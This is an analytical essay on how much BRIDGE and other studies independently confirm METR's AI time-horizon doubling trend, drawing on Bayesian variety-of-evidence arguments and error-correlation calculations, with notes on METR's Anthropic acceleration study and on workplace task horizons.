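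The join between short and long tasks cannot explain why horizons kept doubling every few months after 2024, because all recent frontier systems are far beyond the single-step tasks. But it could make earlier growth look too slow. This makes the shared acceleration weaker evidence than it first appears, though the continued growth in both measures does not depend on the join.

### METR's study of Anthropic

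METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports a more recent acceleration inside one company. METR staff spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. Their main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to the result quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

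This ratio needs no human times either. METR was an external team working with Anthropic's data. It could catch mistakes in the company's analysis, but any error in how Anthropic ran its benchmarks would have carried over into METR's results. METR could also see scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The newsletter thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress, while the internal models make a lasting acceleration harder to deny.

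Nobody else can repeat the full analysis, either. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The study gives outsiders who trust METR a reason to trust the number, but that is a different kind of support from data they could examine themselves.

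The result also depends on which developers' models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The 1.4 figure is more relevant to the time-horizon trend, which follows the best systems from any company.

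According to the same account, METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first would matter more here, because underestimating the earlier growth rate could inflate the ratio. If Anthropic's true growth before October 2025 was 36% faster than its scores showed, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.4 without any change in the recent data.

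METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade. The same limit applies to nearly all the evidence so far, since hacking exercises, software issues and exam questions all have checkable answers.

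### Task lengths at work

Data from inside AI companies cover messier work and show much shorter horizons. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses figures that OpenAI and Google published in the autumn of 2026 on how often their AI systems succeed at staff tasks of different lengths. He puts the 80% horizon at around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly six and nine hours. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's workplace horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict.

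The 16-minute figure is Naam's adjustment of OpenAI's data. OpenAI reports a shorter horizon, which he raised to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the AI systems use. The benchmark figure is also an estimate, converted from index scores into hours because METR has not measured horizons this long at 80% success. METR's result for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, 3 hours and 6 minutes, is about 12 times OpenAI's adjusted figure and 21 times Google's, although that model is older than some of the systems in the workplace data.

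Much of the difference in level may come from the expertise of the people who would otherwise do the work. METR's human times are for skilled newcomers, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could therefore take one of METR's contractors more than two hours. A tenfold difference would reduce the gaps from factors of 33 and 41 to about three and four. Using 80% horizons adds uncertainty, because they depend heavily on the method of analysis.

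A gap of constant size would not affect the doubling time, so Naam's claim about growth is the more important one for METR's trend. That claim rests on OpenAI's data alone, because Google published figures for only one period. In September, OpenAI released monthly data for January to July, and in November it published a longer series with an updated method. June to October is four months, so a doubling time of four months predicts one doubling. Even with no growth, OpenAI's horizon would be only a factor of two below the prediction, which is small compared with the uncertainty in any one 80% horizon. A persistent shortfall over a year or more would be much harder to attribute to that uncertainty.

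The two horizons also respond differently to progress. METR gives successive systems largely the same tasks, whereas staff choose what to delegate and can choose differently as the systems improve. If a better system starts to succeed at nearly all the well-defined half-hour tasks that staff give it, they may also give it vaguer half-hour tasks that they used to do themselves. The success rate for half-hour tasks could then stay the same, and the workplace horizon would not grow, even though the system had become more useful.

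Growth at work could also seem slow because METR's human times are stretched, in which case METR would be counting more doublings than really happened. The published workplace data can't separate that explanation from a change in what people delegate, or from benchmarks being easier to improve on than real work. OpenAI or Google could separate them by keeping a fixed sample of old workplace tasks, timing both insiders and newcomers on them, and running each new system on it.

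## Deciding how much weight the agreement deserves

A second study that agrees with the first provides the strongest support when the two could have gone wrong for different reasons. METR and BRIDGE could have gone wrong partly for the same reasons, so BRIDGE's agreement provides some support, but less than a fully independent measurement would. Philosophers of science have studied why varied evidence is stronger, and their work helps in judging how much support a reproduction adds. Two short calculations can then give a rough estimate of the amount.

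### Why varied evidence should confirm more

The usual argument for giving weight to agreement is that separate mistakes rarely coincide. Suppose each of three methods has a 20% chance of misleading us. If they fail independently, all three mislead us only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they fail together because they depend on the same faulty part, the chance is still 20%, however many such methods we add. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, credits a version of this argument to the philosopher William Wimsatt.

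Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and update them on evidence, call the general idea the variety-of-evidence thesis. It holds that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, takes "other things being equal" to mean that the hypothesis starts from the same probability in both cases and that each piece of evidence is equally strong on its own. "Diverse" has several meanings, but the most important here is that the sources do not share reasons for being unreliable. Two studies with a large shared error are not diverse in this sense, even if different teams ran them using different methods.

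### When one instrument beats two

Bovens and Hartmann (2002) showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that the thesis can fail. In their model, a reliable instrument is always right and an unreliable one reports at random. We have one positive report from an instrument that could be either kind, and we can get a second report from the same instrument or from a separate one.

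A second positive report from a separate instrument has the advantage of independence, but one from the same instrument makes it less likely that the instrument's reports are random, and so makes both reports more credible. Bovens and Hartmann found that this gain in credibility outweighs the advantage of independence when we have little trust in the instrument and an unreliable one would rarely give a positive report. Two positive reports from one instrument are stronger evidence than one from each of two instruments when the probability that an instrument is unreliable, multiplied by the probability that an unreliable instrument gives a negative report, is more than one half.

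For example, suppose the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report 20% of the time. The product is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. One positive report raises the hypothesis's probability to 69%. A second positive report raises it to 84% if it comes from a separate instrument, but to 88% if it comes from the same one.

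Another result from Bovens and Hartmann seems to favour reusing a calibration. They considered checking an instrument against a more reliable one, and found that for ordinary values it is better to check two readings against the same calibrating instrument than against a different one for each. The reason is similar, in that consistent reports from one calibrating instrument make that instrument more credible.

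If these results applied to METR's human times, a reproduction that reused those times might be better evidence than one that replaced them. But both results depend on unreliable instruments giving random readings.

### A fixed bias in the calibration

Claveau objects that unreliable sources in science seldom behave like dice. If a researcher computes the same correlation twice from the same unsuitable data, both answers will be the same, and the match says nothing about whether the data were suitable. He therefore changed the model so that an unreliable source has a fixed bias, either always towards a positive report or always towards a negative one. With the same inputs as before, the results are:

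| Evidence | Unreliable sources answer at random | Unreliable sources have a fixed bias |
|---|---|---|
| One positive report | 69% | 69% |
| Two from the same source | 88% | 69% |
| Two from separate sources | 84% | 84% |

If a source's bias is fixed, its second report adds nothing, because it was bound to match the first. Claveau proves that in this case two reports from fully independent sources are always stronger evidence than two from the same source.

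The fixed-bias model is much closer to what BRIDGE did, because BRIDGE reused METR's recorded human times instead of having people do the tasks again. Bovens and Hartmann note that their independence assumptions need relaxing for an instrument that gives "accurate measurements of other features than what it is supposed to measure". Human times could be wrong in this way, for example by accurately recording how long newcomers take when the question is how long experts take.

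Claveau's model doesn't fit perfectly either, because his unreliable sources give no information about the hypothesis. He leaves miscalibrated sources, such as a clock that runs late by a fixed amount, for later work. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) makes the same criticism of both models. If METR's human times are stretched, they are miscalibrated but still informative, since anyone who knew the size of the stretch could correct the doubling time.

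METR and BRIDGE would agree equally closely with or without a stretch, so their agreement is not evidence for or against one. Anyone who thought there was a 15% chance of a serious stretch before reading BRIDGE should therefore still think so afterwards, unless BRIDGE's other results provide evidence about it.

Stretching the calibration scale changes the doubling time but not whether growth is exponential. BRIDGE can therefore provide more evidence that growth is exponential than that the doubling time is six or seven months. However, both studies assume a straight calibration line.

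### Sources that share some of their faults

Most pairs of studies are only partly independent. Claveau gives the example of OPERA, a physics experiment that appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Another experiment, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam from CERN but a different detector. ICARUS could therefore expose a fault in OPERA's detector, which turned out to be the cause of OPERA's result, but a fault in the beam might have distorted both results. Similarly, BRIDGE reuses METR's human times but applies its own statistical method, so it could expose a fault in METR's method, but errors in the human times might distort both results.

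To model such cases, Claveau introduced a scale from 0, where two sources are always reliable or biased together, to 1, where they are fully independent. Suppose a source has a 70% chance of being reliable, an unreliable one is equally likely to be biased in either direction, and the hypothesis starts at 50%. One positive report raises it to 85%. A second leaves it at 85% if the sources are fully dependent, but raises it to 93% at the midpoint of the scale and 97% if they are fully independent. Partial independence can therefore strengthen the evidence considerably, as long as the parts that differ could plausibly have failed.

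Even in this version, more independence does not always help, because two positive reports from more independent sources sometimes make us trust those sources less. But Claveau found such exceptions only where a source had less than an 18% chance of being reliable to begin with. Few people who use METR's trend would trust its human times that little.

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found exceptions that are harder to dismiss when they looked at a second kind of variety, in which the reports concern different consequences of the hypothesis. In one example, a source has a 75% chance of being reliable, and each consequence is rare, occurring in a third of the cases where the hypothesis is true and in 1% of the cases where it is false. A first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A positive report from the same source about a different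 consequence then lowers it to 67%, because both consequences are rare and a source biased towards positive reports has become the likelier explanation. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

When a study applies one borrowed scale to many benchmarks, similar doubling times on software, mathematics and hacking tasks may be varied evidence for the trend, or they may result from a conversion that builds in that pace, as the conversion of Epoch's index into hours largely does.

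### Could the new result have ruled out a rival?

Schupbach thinks independence is the wrong thing to measure. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw it in pollen grains from one plant and wondered whether their unusual shape was responsible. Pollen from other plants moved too. To check whether something in living matter caused the motion, he tried powdered minerals and saw the same thing.

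These experiments were far from independent, since they shared most of their equipment and conditions, and a fault in one would often have been a fault in the others. But each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. On Schupbach's account, a new result adds useful variety if the favoured hypothesis would lead us to expect it and some remaining rival would lead us to expect a different result, regardless of how much the two experiments differ overall.

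His criterion is easy to apply to a reproduction. For each rival explanation of METR's trend, we can ask whether BRIDGE would probably have found something different if that explanation were true.

| Rival explanation of METR's trend | Would BRIDGE probably have disagreed? | A test that could rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| METR's curve fitting greatly exaggerates growth | Yes | BRIDGE |
| METR's tasks happen to favour newer systems | Only for the newest systems | Trends on other tasks |
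| METR's runs of the oldest systems are faulty | No | New runs of those systems |
| METR's human times are stretched | No | New timings of the same tasks |
| Difficulty does not rise steadily with human time | No, because it also fits a straight line | A curved fit, then new timings |

BRIDGE is good evidence against the first explanation, some evidence against the second, and no evidence against the others. Timing people on METR's long tasks again would change far less of METR's method than BRIDGE did, but it would test the human completion times much better.

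Schupbach developed his account for both experiments and models, but *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines its limits for models. Those limits matter here because, for the older systems, BRIDGE is mostly a second model of METR's data. Agreement on those systems can show that a result doesn't depend on one model's assumptions, but not that the data were right.

### How many studies the agreement is worth

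Schupbach's criterion identifies which explanations a reproduction can test. For the precision of a doubling time, a standard formula from statistics gives a rough measure of how much the reproduction adds. Suppose that n studies estimate the same quantity with equal precision, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. (This r is a correlation, not the growth rate of ability that had the same letter earlier.) The variance of their average is the variance of one study multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With fully independent studies, that factor would be 1/n. The studies are therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

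effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If each study has a shared error and a separate error, r is the fraction of the total variance that comes from the shared error. If both errors are 15%, r = 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.5, and two studies count as 2 / (1 + 0.5), or about 1.33, independent studies. Adding more studies raises the effective number towards a limit of 1/r, which is 2 in this case.

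| Correlation r | Two studies count as | Five studies count as | Most that any number can count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | No limit |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.11 |

The limit exists because averaging reduces only the separate errors. In the example, one study has a total error of about 21%. Averaging two studies that share human times reduces it to 18%, and averaging an unlimited number reduces it to 15%. Two studies with no shared errors also reach 15%, so one fully independent study would add as much to the original as an unlimited number of reproductions that reuse its human times.

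### Choosing r without measuring it

We can't measure r for METR and BRIDGE, because that would take many pairs of studies and knowledge of the true doubling time. We also can't infer it from how close the two results are. The gap between them depends on their separate errors, so a small gap is compatible with any amount of shared error.

We can list the possible errors, estimate the size of each, and sort them into shared and separate. The list of inputs from tracing a reproduction is a good starting point. For METR and BRIDGE, suppose that errors in the human times could change the long-run doubling time by about 8%, as would happen if the times were right for the shortest tasks but double the correct value for the longest. Suppose also that each study has a separate error of about 10%, close to the 9% standard error implied by METR's own confidence interval. Then r is 64/164, or 0.39,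 and the two studies count as 1.44 independent studies.

But that sorting overstates how independent the two studies are, because METR's confidence interval partly reflects its choice of tasks, and BRIDGE uses the same tasks and runs for the older systems. If we count some of this error as shared, so that the shared error is 11% and the separate error 7%, r rises to 0.71 and the two studies count as 1.17 independent studies. On these assumptions, BRIDGE adds between about a sixth and a little under half of an independent study, so it deserves some weight, but less than a full second measurement.

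Any error that could be either shared between the studies or specific to one should be counted as shared in at least one version of the calculation. If the conclusion holds for both the low and the high value of r, the exact value doesn't matter. Otherwise, the weight of the agreement depends on an error nobody has measured. When even rough sizes for the errors are unavailable, r = 0.5 is a reasonable starting point for a study that borrows the calibration and replaces most of the rest, but it is only a convention. A study that re-analyses the same runs and human times should have an r of 0.9 or above.

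How much a second study adds also depends on which claim it tests. Timing errors matter more for the trend since 2024, which covers a shorter range of task lengths. If the shared error is 20% and the separate error is 10%, r is 0.8, and a second study of the recent trend on METR's scale would raise the effective number of independent studies from 1 to only 1.11.

The formula assumes equally precise studies, and a reproduction that is much noisier than the original adds even less. It also deals only with precision, so to judge whether the trend is real at all, we need to compare explanations.

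### Weighing three explanations

Suppose there are three possible explanations for METR's doubling time. Say there is a 70% chance that the trend is real, with horizons growing about as fast as METR found; a 15% chance that it is a calibration artefact, produced by errors in the human times; and a 15% chance that it is an analysis artefact, produced by METR's statistical method.

A reproduction that uses METR's human times finds a similar doubling time. This agreement was 80% likely if the trend is real, and also 80% likely if the trend is a calibration artefact, because the reproduction would inherit the error. It was only 20% likely if the trend is an analysis artefact, because the new method would match only by luck. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each starting probability by the chance of agreement, which gives 0.56, 0.12 and 0.03, and then divide each result by their total of 0.71.

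| Explanation | Before | After agreement on METR's human times | After agreement on separate human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real trend | 70% | 79% | 90% |
| Calibration artefact | 15% | 17% | 5% |
| Analysis artefact | 15% | 4% | 5% |

The reproduction nearly rules out an analysis artefact, which makes a real trend more likely and also slightly raises the probability of a calibration artefact. Both probabilities rise by the same factor, so a real trend remains 4.7 times as likely as a calibration artefact.

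The last column assumes the second study has its own human times, which would make agreement only 20% likely under either artefact. The three products are then 0.56, 0.03 and 0.03.

More reproductions on METR's scale would soon add little. A second one would raise the probability that the trend is real to 81% if its own errors were independent of the first's, and no number of them could raise it above 82%. A single reproduction that agreed using separate human times would raise it above that limit.

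All of these inputs are illustrative, and the chances of agreement need the most thought. If any doubling time between three months and a year counts as agreement, even an artefact would often produce it, and the 20% should be much higher. The chances also depend on how comparable the studies are. A study of hacking might find a different pace from METR even if both were right, so agreement under a real trend might be only 50% likely. With that figure, a match on separate human times raises the probability of a real trend to 85% and lowers that of a calibration artefact to 7%. Such a match is weaker evidence than one on METR's own tasks would be, but it still tests the human times, which BRIDGE does not.

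The example also treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, but a real trend and a modest stretch can exist together. The artefact is best defined as an error large enough to change the conclusion, such as one that would turn a doubling time of six months into nine.

### Counting the human times behind quoted figures

People can make the same counting mistake even when no one claims to have reproduced a result. Commentators often quote several doubling times together, and similar numbers from different organisations look as if they confirm one another.

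The figures to weigh are METR's own, BRIDGE's six months, and three close to four months. AISI's refit of METR's horizons gives 4.2 months, which AISI says falls to four when Claude Mythos Preview is included. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, of the forecasting group AI Futures, give 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Anthropic gives "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (2026). The AI Futures and Anthropic figures both appear to be readings of METR's horizons, not measurements with new human times.

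| Quoted figure | Period | AI results | Human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | METR's | METR's |
| METR, 89 days | Since 2024 | METR's | METR's |
| AISI's refit, 4.2 months | Since late 2024 | METR's | METR's |
| AI Futures, 4 to 4.5 months | Recent | Apparently METR's | Apparently METR's |
| Anthropic, roughly four months | Recent | Apparently METR's | Apparently METR's |
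| BRIDGE, about six months | 2019 to late 2025 | METR's and others | METR's |

Five organisations or teams produced these figures, but they probably relied on only one set of human times. The three figures near four months are close to one measurement analysed three times. With r at 0.9, they count as 1.07 independent studies. They can still help check how much the answer depends on the period, the success level and the choice of systems.

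BRIDGE includes new AI results, so it adds more evidence than another refit would. But it supports only METR's figure for the period since 2019, not the four-month figures.

BRIDGE provides another apparent confirmation. Liu and colleagues describe the growth in Epoch's index as broadly consistent with their own, and argue that several independent forecasting efforts are valuable because comparing them shows which estimates are robust. That is a good reason to compare methods, but once someone has used METR's horizons to convert the index into hours, METR, BRIDGE and the index together provide only one set of human times.

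AISI's own 4.7-month trend for hacking would add a second set of human times, and Lyptus's study would add a third. Quoted along with their differences in field and method, these would be better evidence that METR's pace doesn't depend on METR's timings than another analysis of METR's data.

### Wording for a careful report

A report that cites METR and BRIDGE together could put it like this:

METR found that the time horizon of leading AI systems doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. A separate team, using a different statistical method and some new AI results, found a doubling time of about six months. That team used METR's human task-completion times to set its time scale, so the agreement makes a large error in METR's analysis less likely but does not test whether those times are accurate.

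For the recent trend, the report could write:

Several analyses of METR's data put the recent doubling time at about four months. AISI found 4.7 months for hacking tasks, using its own figures for how long the tasks take humans.

If there is room for only one sentence, "BRIDGE reproduces METR's trend using METR's time scale" is more accurate than saying that BRIDGE reproduces the trend independently.
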